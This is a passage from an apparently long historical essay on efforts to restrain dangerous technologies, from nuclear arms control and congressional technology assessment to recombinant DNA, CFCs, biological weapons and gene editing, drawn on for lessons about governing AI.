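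Inspection posed a similar difficulty, because inspectors with enough access to find a hidden bomb plant would also learn a great deal about a country's defences. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have reassured the United States without seeming to the Soviet Union like a threat to its existence.

Neither government was strongly committed to a deal. The historian David Holloway notes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, and expected to keep their monopoly for years. Quarrels over Poland and Iran, and the discovery of Soviet spies, further reduced trust.

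Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" and think that better diplomacy alone would probably not have prevented it. Success would have required something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945 or a Soviet Union as well armed as the United States. They also find that by mid-1946 the American administration had given up hope of agreement and, much like the Soviets, was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Since the talks were hardly a serious attempt at control, their collapse is weak evidence that a serious attempt would have failed and better evidence that it is hard to get rivals to make one.

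### Von Neumann's answer

The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. During this build-up, the mathematician John von Neumann, by then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, concluded in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) that there was no general remedy for dangerous technology.

Von Neumann argued that earlier generations had absorbed faster technical progress by spreading it over a larger area, but that the newest technologies affected the whole earth and left nowhere to expand. Nuclear weapons were one example. He also expected governments to learn to control the climate, and a government that changed its own weather would change its neighbours' too.

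He then considered separating good technologies from bad ones and found it impossible. Useful and harmful techniques are closely linked everywhere, as with reactors that produce both electricity and plutonium, so a government cannot ban the harmful ones or keep them secret without losing the useful ones. A ban on all technical progress would be consistent, but he thought people would accept one only after the disasters it was meant to prevent.

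Von Neumann thought the only option left was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", made day by day or year by year. He expected technology to transform politics profoundly, but he thought most early guesses about how were wrong, so he did not design a new world order and asked only for patience, flexibility and intelligence.

Von Neumann's approach resembles Popper's piecemeal reform, but Popper's reformer learns from mistakes, and a mistake with nuclear weapons might leave no chance to learn. Von Neumann therefore needed governments to make correct decisions, and he did not explain how they would do so. He may also have given up too soon on separating harmful applications of a technology from useful ones, because a treaty can sometimes control one visible step in making a weapon even when both applications rely on the same knowledge.

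### Two partial agreements

The test ban of 1963 was an agreement of this kind. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. The ban did not cover underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes without on-site inspections. In March President Kennedy had refused any treaty that would let the Soviets test underground without detection (Real Time 1960s, *Highlights from President Kennedy's News Conference*). By mid-September more than 90 governments had signed (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*), but France and China had not.

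The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop the arms race. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and all the later tests were underground.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted international inspection of their civilian nuclear material. The five states that had tested weapons by 1967 could keep them, but any that joined had to promise not to pass them on and to negotiate towards disarmament. All members kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy.

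The Non-Proliferation Treaty was close to the arrangement that Oppenheimer's group had rejected, in which nations owned the dangerous plants and an outside agency inspected them. The group's worry about inspection proved partly right. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. But the treaty's advantage over the plans of 1946 was that it did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to disarm first.

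### Kennedy's forecast and the number today

In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, Kennedy feared there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) also quotes him as saying that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have the weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

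Kennedy's forecast was conditional, so the gap does not show that he was wrong. Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963* quotes the condition as "unless we are successful", and he was arguing for a test ban. Forecasts of this kind also tend to include countries that could build a bomb, many of which never wanted one.

The effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is hard to measure because states with no interest in nuclear weapons had the least reason to stay out. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 and still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

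Other scholars give more weight to alliances. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and in the 1970s Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons work. The historian Francis Gavin argued in 2015 that the United States had long worked to keep even its allies from getting the bomb, using the treaty along with guarantees, threats and sanctions. If so, it makes little sense to credit the treaty and the alliances separately, because Washington learned from inspections when to apply pressure and could cite the treaty when it did.

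Cost and technical difficulty also mattered. Sweden abandoned its programme in the 1960s partly because a bomb would have taken money from its conventional forces. But cost and difficulty alone cannot explain the gap, since West Germany and Japan could have afforded a bomb and had the engineers to build one.

### Foresight without agreement

Accurate forecasts helped to start the arms race rather than prevent it. Szilard feared a German bomb, and after failing to keep fission secret, he worked with Albert Einstein to get the American government to organise fission research. Franck and colleagues gave this fear as the main reason American scientists had built the weapon so quickly, although the German programme had not progressed far. Someone who foresees a dangerous technology but cannot make an agreement with a rival has a strong reason to build it first. Later theorists of military competition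 generalised this problem.

Control was most effective where the physical requirements for building a bomb made it easier. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both normally require large, unusual plants. Scarcity of materials did not protect the American monopoly, although Groves had counted on a Soviet shortage of good ore. The Chicago scientists had thought such a shortage unlikely in so large a country. Still, the need for scarce materials gave inspectors something to measure. Because there were few producers, nearly all of them governments, a handful of suppliers could also demand inspections in exchange for reactors and fuel. India showed the limits of these controls in 1974, when it tested a device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

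Countries could detect each other's open-air nuclear tests. American aircraft collected debris from the first Soviet test within days. Governments could therefore check whether others were observing the 1963 test ban without relying on their word. But a state can build a simple uranium bomb without testing it, as the United States did with the one it dropped on Hiroshima.

Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied this history for its lessons about AI, warn that these advantages may not carry over to AI. Private companies do most of the work on it, the knowledge is more widely shared, and AI development is harder for outsiders to verify than a nuclear test.

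## Technology assessment and the Collingridge dilemma, 1966–1995

The planning committee that surveyed inventions in 1937 recommended that the American government study their social effects permanently. Congress created an office to do this in 1972, mainly because it had come to distrust the advice it received. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Senator Edward Bartlett, who complained in 1963 that committees often relied on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money.

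### A forecasting office for Congress

A House subcommittee on science chaired by Emilio Daddario brought the phrase "technology assessment" into use in 1966, and Daddario proposed a body to carry out such assessments. In the 1972 debate on the plan, Representative Chuck Mosher said legislators were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts of the executive agencies. Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act that October, creating the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give early indications of the good and bad effects of technologies. Legislators also wanted the office to help them question the President's officials.

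The chair of any congressional committee could request a study from the Office of Technology Assessment, including on behalf of the committee's minority. The office's governing board could also request one, and the director could start one after consulting the board. The board had six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party. For a full assessment, the staff normally convened a panel of outside experts and interested groups, hired contractors to write background papers and sent drafts to outside reviewers. The final report set out Congress's options and their likely consequences but did not recommend one. The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, with at most 143 permanent staff.

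Its study of lie detectors shows how an assessment could contribute to a law. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraphs more widely on government employees, partly to find out who was leaking secrets. A polygraph records breathing, pulse and sweating while a person answers questions. The House Committee on Government Operations asked the office whether the tests were valid. The office's staff reviewed the existing research. In November they reported some evidence for using polygraphs to investigate specific crimes, but very little for using them to screen employees.

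Screening employees with lie detectors is difficult because few of the people tested have done anything wrong. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 employees are leaking secrets, and that the test is right 90 percent of the time for both guilty and innocent people. It will catch 9 leakers and wrongly implicate 99 other employees. Opponents of the tests cited the office's report in later debates, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using lie detectors. The law exempted government agencies, although their plans had prompted the study. The report was only one influence on the law, but it was published well before Congress acted.

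Other reports came too late. A full assessment could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that Congress had often made its decision well before the report appeared. The office was also trying to do two jobs, helping committees with current bills and warning of problems they had not yet noticed. According to the encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment*, the office's second director, Russell Peterson, wanted more independence from the committees and published his own list of priorities, from space technology to the effects of technology on employment. Choosing its own subjects could help the office give early warnings, but the committees wanted help with their bills, and Congress controlled the budget.

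Critics accused the office of bias even though it avoided making recommendations. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. Carter thought a nearly perfect defence was so unlikely that policy should not depend on one. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused staff of trying to discredit the programme, and experts from the programme's own office and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory questioned the paper's accuracy. The director, Jack Gibbons, asked three analysts to review the paper, and they commended it, though Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Richard Sclove later argued more generally that any assessment involves value judgements about what to study, and that the office's neutral style concealed them.

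In 1995 a new Republican majority, elected on a promise to shrink the government, closed the office. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill, admitted that the office had done a good job but said that other agencies could do its work. The House voted to move the office's functions to the Congressional Research Service, but a Senate committee objected that the merger would harm that agency. The final law paid only for an orderly closure. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* points out that critics had raised similar doubts when the office was first proposed. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, and since 2002 it has paid its auditors, the Government Accountability Office, for some technology assessments.

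The office's closure is weak evidence against forecasting, because critics complained mainly about delay, duplication and political bias, and seldom argued that its predictions had turned out wrong.

Several European parliaments had set up similar offices by then, and most survived. In the French office, founded in 1983, members of parliament investigate and write the reports themselves. Britain's office, founded in 1989, is best known for briefings of a few pages. A research institute has carried out studies for the German parliament since 1990. The Danish Board of Technology relied more on ordinary citizens. In its consensus conferences, about fifteen lay people spent two weekends learning about a subject, then questioned experts in public and wrote recommendations. After the first conference, on gene technology in 1987, the Danish parliament excluded work on genetically modified animals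 from a national research programme. The board lost its official status in 2012 and became a private foundation.

### The two halves of the dilemma

David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at Aston University in Birmingham, published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. His argument implied that Congress had given its new Office of Technology Assessment an impossible task.

Collingridge's dilemma combines a problem of information with a problem of power. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify restricting it. These effects depend on how people will use the technology, how many will use it and what else they will come to use with it. On the problem of power, Genus and Stirling quote Collingridge's statement that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

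Entrenchment is the best-known reason for the loss of power, but Collingridge identified others. Competing firms or states may all try to perfect the same design, so nobody develops an alternative. Experts who have built their careers on a technology may dismiss criticism of it. Large projects are also slow to correct, because they take years to build and the money is spent before anyone learns whether they work. His examples included nuclear power, the American space shuttle, prefabricated tower blocks and large irrigation schemes.

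### Lead in petrol as a decision under ignorance

Leaded petrol was one of Collingridge's cases, and he supervised a doctoral thesis on it. The thesis, *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead* (McEvoy, 1979), described what a British minister could have known at the time. Car exhaust accounted for more than 90 percent of the lead in the air, but nobody had shown conclusively that this amount did any harm.

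Robert Kehoe, the leading American authority on lead and a medical adviser to the industry, held that lead was harmful only above 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood. British city dwellers had between 10 and 25, less than a third of that threshold. Kehoe had found up to 15 micrograms in rural Mexicans who lived far from any industrial source, and he concluded that such levels were natural and therefore safe. The geochemist Clair Patterson thought the natural level was about 0.2 micrograms. If he was right, British city dwellers had 50 to 125 times the natural amount, which made it much harder to assume that they were safe.

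Some studies had linked low levels of lead to hyperactivity and reduced intelligence in children, but the evidence was disputed. Removing the lead would waste a great deal of money if it turned out to be harmless. If the minister waited for proof and the fears were justified, children might suffer permanent damage in the meantime. Cost-benefit analysis could not settle the matter because nobody could put a value on the benefit.

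McEvoy therefore proposed comparing measures, such as exhaust filters and unleaded fuel, by how much each would cost per microgram of lead removed from the average person's blood. The government could treat the cost of the cheapest measure as an insurance premium. If the premium seemed too high for such an uncertain danger, the government could spend the money on something else, such as cancer research.

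By then the power half of the dilemma also applied. Engine makers had designed engines for leaded fuel, and refiners depended on lead to make petrol that burned smoothly in them. Removing it meant changing the engines or buying new refinery equipment and using more crude oil. Companies also defended their investments. Chemistry World's *The rise and fall of leaded petrol* describes the intensity of the fuel companies' fight for the additive as amazing in hindsight.

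Collingridge used Kehoe's dominance as an example of how relying on a few experts can delay correction. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe’s Paradigm of ‘‘Show Me the Data’’* (Nriagu, 1998) traces this dominance to a rule Kehoe set out in 1925, which accepted only hard evidence of harm and dismissed expectations as conjecture. Under this rule, the industry largely regulated itself, and critics had to prove harm using data that few people outside the industry were collecting.

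### Why better forecasts were not the answer

Collingridge thought that spending more on forecasting could not solve the information half of the dilemma, because a technology's development depends on too many unknown factors for anyone to foresee it in detail. He took from Popper the view that people will always make mistakes and should arrange to discover them. He also objected to the idea that a decision is rational only if someone can fully justify it beforehand, because he thought this idea encourages experts to hide how little they know. In his view, assigning probabilities to the possible outcomes does not help much if nobody has thought of the outcome that matters.

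Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Collingridge called one version of this the hedging circle, using electricity as his example. Planners who fear a shortage assume that demand will grow quickly and build large power stations. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, so the forecast seems correct. Nobody learns whether insulation and smaller power stations would have been better, since the planners counted only the cost of having too little power.

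### Choosing technologies that are cheap to correct

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer technologies whose errors people can detect quickly and correct cheaply. Such technologies usually come in small units, are quick to build, have low fixed costs and need no specialised infrastructure. He also advised societies to keep several alternatives in use, so that they can abandon one without great loss, and to keep monitoring technologies after they become entrenched.

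A hypothetical example shows why flexibility can be worth paying for. Suppose a utility can build one large power station for £1,000 million, or ten small ones with the same total output for £120 million each. If demand grows as forecast, the small stations cost £200 million more. If it grows only half as much, the utility can stop after five and spend £400 million less than on the large station. A planner who knew the odds would choose the small stations whenever the chance of low demand was above one in three. Collingridge assumed that planners do not know the odds, but they would still have a reason to choose the small stations, because the most they could lose by doing so is £200 million, compared with £400 million if they chose the large one.

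Collingridge's advice is harder to apply to leaded petrol. In the 1920s the additive required little special equipment and would have been cheap to withdraw, so it met most of his criteria for a flexible technology. But an error in adopting it was very hard to detect, because nobody could reliably measure small amounts of lead. Following his advice would have meant investing in measurement and keeping alcohol blends, which also prevented engine knock, in wide use.

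*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* warns that if governments took his criteria seriously, they might end up with no new technologies. This seems too strong, since many useful inventions come in small units that people can easily abandon. But a railway or a sewer network is worth little until much of it exists, and a society that rejected all inflexible technologies would have neither. Genus and Stirling point to a similar problem in responding to climate change, which seems to require large changes faster than small, reversible steps would allow. They also note that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them or give them influence over powerful firms.

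### How much is unknown at the start, and how costly is late change?

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the environmental and safety record of the following decades, tests the dilemma most directly. It points out that a new technology often causes harm in familiar ways. A new engine still burns fuel and a new factory still discharges waste, and chemists can often predict what these substances will do even if they know little about the machine. Most successes in controlling technological risks involved familiar harms of this kind. Harm was hardest to foresee when it came through a mechanism nobody had identified, depended on how people changed their behaviour, or came from a technology so general that its uses were hard to list.

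In the case of lead, part of the necessary knowledge existed from the start. BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?* reports that Alice Hamilton, the country's foremost authority on lead, told the federal conference of May 1925 that wherever lead is used, somebody is eventually poisoned. Some American cities and states banned leaded petrol in the mid-1920s. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, people later forgot this debate so completely that none of the lawyers in the 1974 lawsuits knew about it. The nature of the harm was better understood than its scale, since nobody in 1925 knew how much harm small amounts would do to millions of people.

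People can also judge a technology's purpose without knowing its effects. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* makes this argument about modern research, much of which has a stated practical purpose from the start. A government can reject a project with an objectionable aim, such as a more lethal nerve gas, before anyone knows whether it will work. But judging purpose would not have helped with leaded gasoline, because the lead was added only to make engines run better.

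The claim about late change also needs qualifying. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that opponents of pollution often lose at first but win later, as the damage grows more obvious and engineers find cheaper ways to prevent it. Car makers sold millions of dirty cars before governments made them clean up the exhaust. In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that removing most of the remaining lead from American petrol would bring benefits several times greater than the cost. Six years earlier, McEvoy had thought it impossible to value such benefits. The international treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer likewise replaced products already in wide use. Late control of this kind succeeds only if the damage stops or heals once the pollution ends, and it does little for children already poisoned.

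Nuclear power, which Collingridge regarded as a leading example of his dilemma, is a mixed case. The article counts its safety record as a success, because operators built in several layers of protection and regulators had only a small number of plants to watch. It puts the deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster at about 35 soon afterward and a projected 4,000 from cancer. By comparison, pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. But Collingridge also objected to nuclear power on grounds of cost and flexibility, and there the evidence supports him. American utilities ordered reactors because they expected demand to grow rapidly, then cancelled more than 100 of them when growth slowed, some after spending very large sums.

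### Changing the design process

If effects are hard to predict and finished products are hard to change, assessors can try to influence a technology while its developers are still designing it. Dutch researchers, including Arie Rip and Johan Schot, developed this approach in the 1980s and called it constructive technology assessment. They brought developers together with regulators, possible users and critics, often to discuss written scenarios of how each group might react to the others' decisions. A firm might learn, for example, that insurers would not cover its product unless the product was made from a different material.

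Rip and his colleagues used such workshops in a large Dutch nanotechnology programme in the 2000s. Participants learned what other groups expected and sometimes revised their own plans, but it is hard to find a product that the workshops clearly changed. Genus and Stirling also criticise the approach for concentrating on firms, officials and organised groups, and giving ordinary citizens a secondary role.

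In the United States, the political scientist David Guston promoted a related approach called anticipatory governance. He wanted institutions to prepare for several possible futures instead of trying to predict one. They would do this by imagining different outcomes, consulting the public and having social scientists work alongside laboratory researchers. He compared this to physical exercise, which makes people fitter for challenges they cannot foresee. From 2005 the National Science Foundation funded a centre at Arizona State University, led by Guston, to try the approach on nanotechnology.

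One of the centre's projects placed social scientists and philosophers in laboratories for about twelve weeks, where they regularly asked the researchers what they were deciding, what alternatives they had and who might be affected. Some researchers changed their safety practices, waste disposal or choice of materials as a result. In 2008 the centre also helped organise citizens' panels in six places on the use of technology to enhance human abilities. The panels' recommendations were thoughtful but had little visible effect on policy.

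The laboratory changes were useful and cheap, and they came early enough to avoid the power half of the dilemma, the difficulty of changing a technology once it is entrenched. But they were small, and the researchers who made them had agreed to take part. The federal government had already committed to nanotechnology on a large scale, and neither the visiting social scientists nor the citizens' panels had any power to reconsider that decision.

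## Technologies that were restricted or redirected, 1972–2026

The social scientists who visited nanotechnology laboratories could ask questions but not stop experiments. In July 1974, eleven biologists who also had no legal power stopped a class of experiments worldwide by publishing a letter. People who believe that societies can hold back a promising technology often cite this pause, along with the treaties on ozone-destroying chemicals and biological weapons and the widespread refusal to edit the genes of future children.

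### Recombinant DNA

To make recombinant DNA, a biologist cuts a gene out of one organism and joins it to DNA that multiplies inside another, usually the bacterium *E. coli*. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, so an altered strain might escape and spread. Biologists raised this danger at a conference in 1973, and two of them, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, published a letter about it that September. Paul Berg of Stanford University had already postponed a tumour-virus experiment after a colleague objected in 1971.

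*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked other researchers to postpone only the experiments that seemed most dangerous, until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Time's *Doomsday* lists these as work with animal tumour viruses and work that might make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

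Szilard had failed to get a similar agreement in 1939, when Joliot doubted that everyone would keep to it. Berg was better placed, partly because his co-signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the basic technique and had a great deal to lose from a delay. The pause was also meant to be short, and few people saw the research as a race between enemies. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for much of the American work, so a scientist who ignored the pause risked losing a grant.

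The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules*, concluded that most of the work should resume with safeguards matched to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few experiments had to wait. In June 1976 the NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines, which bound the researchers it funded but not private companies.

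The guidelines delayed some laboratories. In 1978 a Harvard group that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to borrow a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England, where it cloned rat insulin by mistake. A group in San Francisco broke the rules in 1977 by using a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it. But compliance was generally good, and the NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, after several years of experiments had produced no sign of the illnesses people feared. By the early 1980s most experiments needed no advance approval. American regulators approved insulin made by bacteria in 1982.

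The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* reports that some critics thought the process too alarmist, while others regard it as successful self-regulation. Both views are defensible, since the caution was reasonable given what biologists knew in 1974, though by 1980 they knew enough to see it as unnecessary. The participants never intended to give up the technology. Their statement in *Science*, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), predicted that it would have significant practical uses.

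### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) made good refrigerants and aerosol propellants because they are stable, non-toxic and do not burn. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability was dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

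Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom is not used up when it destroys ozone, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Less ozone lets more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer reach the ground.

The United States banned CFCs from most aerosol sprays in 1978, before anyone had observed any loss of ozone and on evidence that would have failed the test Kehoe set for lead. Sprays accounted for about half of American CFC use, and manufacturers could switch to other propellants or to pumps. But the ban did not cover refrigerators, foams or solvents, and growing demand for these pushed world CFC use up again in the 1980s.

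In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while researchers were still flying aircraft into the ozone hole to establish its cause. The treaty at first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments ended production almost entirely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so there was little to gain by staying out. From the early 1990s a common fund paid poorer countries to convert their factories.

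Since adopting the Montreal Protocol, the world has eliminated about 99 percent of its production and use of the chemicals the treaty controls. Ozone recovers slowly because CFCs last for decades. A United Nations assessment in 2022 projected that the Antarctic ozone layer would return to its 1980 state around 2066. When the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3 percent a year, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. The comparison probably overstates what the treaty achieved, since some governments would surely have acted as the damage grew.

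Compliance has been good but imperfect. In 2018 scientists reported that the amount of one banned CFC in the air was falling more slowly than it should have been, and others traced much of the excess to eastern China. Emissions dropped within about two years. The main drawback, which few people considered in 1987, was that many of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well.

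### Biological weapons

From 1915, German agents infected horses and mules bound for the Allied armies with anthrax and glanders. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of bacteria in war, but several countries still made and stockpiled such weapons. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. His advisers considered the weapons slow, unpredictable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear arms. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons.

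The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian network of laboratories and factories that worked on biological weapons. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Leading Soviet biologists had persuaded the government that genetic engineering would make new weapons possible. The organisers of the Asilomar conference had left that subject off their agenda.

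In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts disagreed for years about whether to believe them. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. The Biological Weapons Convention had therefore failed for almost twenty years to restrain one of its most powerful members. Negotiators later drafted an inspection scheme, but the United States rejected it in 2001 because it doubted that inspectors would catch violators and feared that inspections would expose its companies' secrets.

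No government now openly claims to have biological weapons, whereas several boast of nuclear ones. This may be partly because of the taboo against biological weapons, and partly because of doubts about their military value, which Nixon's advisers expressed. For states that kept the rules, the main drawback was the risk that a rival would break them.

### Heritable gene editing

A child born from a gene-edited embryo can pass the change on to later generations. The parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe objected to such alterations in 1982, and Germany and Britain were among the first countries to restrict them by law, in 1990. Nobody could make them reliably at the time, but that began to change from 2012 with CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. The organisers of an international summit in 2015 said it would be irresponsible to edit a future child's genes until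 the method was safe and had broad public support.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. Clinics could already prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child, and the edits did not reproduce the natural mutation known to give resistance. Chinese health ministry rules had forbidden pregnancies from edited embryos since 2003 but set no serious penalty. Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, and in December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison. By then a third edited child had been born. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021.

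Most countries with policies on heritable human genome editing prohibit it. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found such policies in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, five of them with possible exceptions, and none expressly allowed them. The United States has no criminal ban, but since 2015 Congress has used the annual budget to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application for a trial.

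Companies have begun to test this consensus. In 2025 several American start-ups announced plans to research embryo editing. One of them, Preventive, raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and said it would not attempt a pregnancy unless the method proved safe. In May of that year, professional societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. The rules were still in force in most of the world in 2026, but a company would need only one country willing to host a clinic.

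So far the ban has done patients little harm. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Testing does not help the few couples whose children would all be affected. Meanwhile, gene editing has advanced quickly in patients' body cells, where the changes are not inherited. Regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for inherited blood disorders, in late 2023.

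### The intervals compared

| Technology | First warning | First binding rule | Years between | Later, stronger rule | Years after warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1973, public letter | 1976, NIH guidelines | 3 | None; relaxed from 1978 | – |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | 1974, chlorine hypothesis | 1978, US aerosol ban | 4 | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 |
| Biological weapons | 1915, German sabotage | 1925, ban on use | 10 | 1972, ban on possession | 57 |
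| Heritable gene editing | 1982, Council of Europe | 1990, German and British laws | 8 | 2021, Chinese criminal law | 39 |

The first binding rules came 3 to 10 years after the first warnings, much sooner than the half-century Ogburn measured for workmen's compensation. These intervals partly depend on what counts as a warning or a rule. Counting Oregon's 1975 law against CFC sprays would shorten the CFC interval from four years to one. If the warning about gene editing dates from CRISPR, the German and British rules came more than twenty years before the warning.

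The first restrictions on a technology usually covered the uses that were easiest to give up. The United States first banned CFCs in most spray cans but not in refrigerators, and the 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of biological weapons but not their production. Stricter rules took longer because they required larger sacrifices.

### Counting technologies that nobody built

Four cases chosen for their fame cannot show how often restraint works, so some researchers have tried to collect more. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, describes technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many at the time thought them inevitable. They include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet computer network, as well as most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. Maas later commented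 that his list had about 160 candidates, many of which still needed investigation.

Maas thinks such lists are too short. The weapons that states built are well known, but a cancelled project may leave little or no record. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, and so miss a deliberate choice to stop developing it. In *No True Scotland*, he extends the point to much older societies and argues that researchers should not dismiss awkward examples merely because they are premodern.

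But Maas's list mixes successful steering with cases where technologies were avoided or abandoned for other reasons. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas also attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars as more masculine, but the electric cars' batteries gave them a short range, and a technology's failure is not evidence of restraint if it failed because it was worse.

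AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a stricter definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm to others. This excludes technologies that were unprofitable or that a developer dropped out of fear for its own safety. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking colleagues and searching related writing, then investigate promising ones.

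AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* is a short list with three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also includes eleven plausible but uninvestigated cases, such as CFCs, human genetic engineering, and biological and other weapons.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering, which would cool the planet, for example by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. The main reason for doubt it gives is that it is unclear who could have captured such gains. A drug company, for example, resisted very little temptation if it would have earned no more by finishing a covid vaccine two months earlier. This doubt is weaker for geoengineering, because even on the lowest estimate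 of benefit, a country that received 2 percent of it would gain $20 billion a year, twice the highest estimate of the cost. But that country would still have to deal with angry neighbours, and the estimates are speculative.

Neither collection solves the problem of selection. Maas worries that researchers fail to find some restrained technologies, but there is also an opposite bias, because people who search for examples of restraint will pass over the technologies that went ahead. A list of 160 would be impressive if 200 technologies had been both tempting and dangerous, but much less so if there had been 20,000. Researchers would have to list the tempting and dangerous technologies of some period first, then check what became of each. AI Impacts' published method doesn't include making such a list.

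The lists are still enough to refute the claim that nobody ever forgoes a valuable technology, since a single sound case would refute it. But we cannot use them to estimate how likely it is that the next valuable technology will be forgone.

### Does restraint work only when it is cheap?

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, argues that societies can easily restrict a technology that has good substitutes. Countries that rejected nuclear power could burn coal or gas, but nothing could replace nuclear weapons, and many countries built them. On this view, once a technology offers an overwhelming economic or military advantage, people may delay or regulate it but will not give it up.

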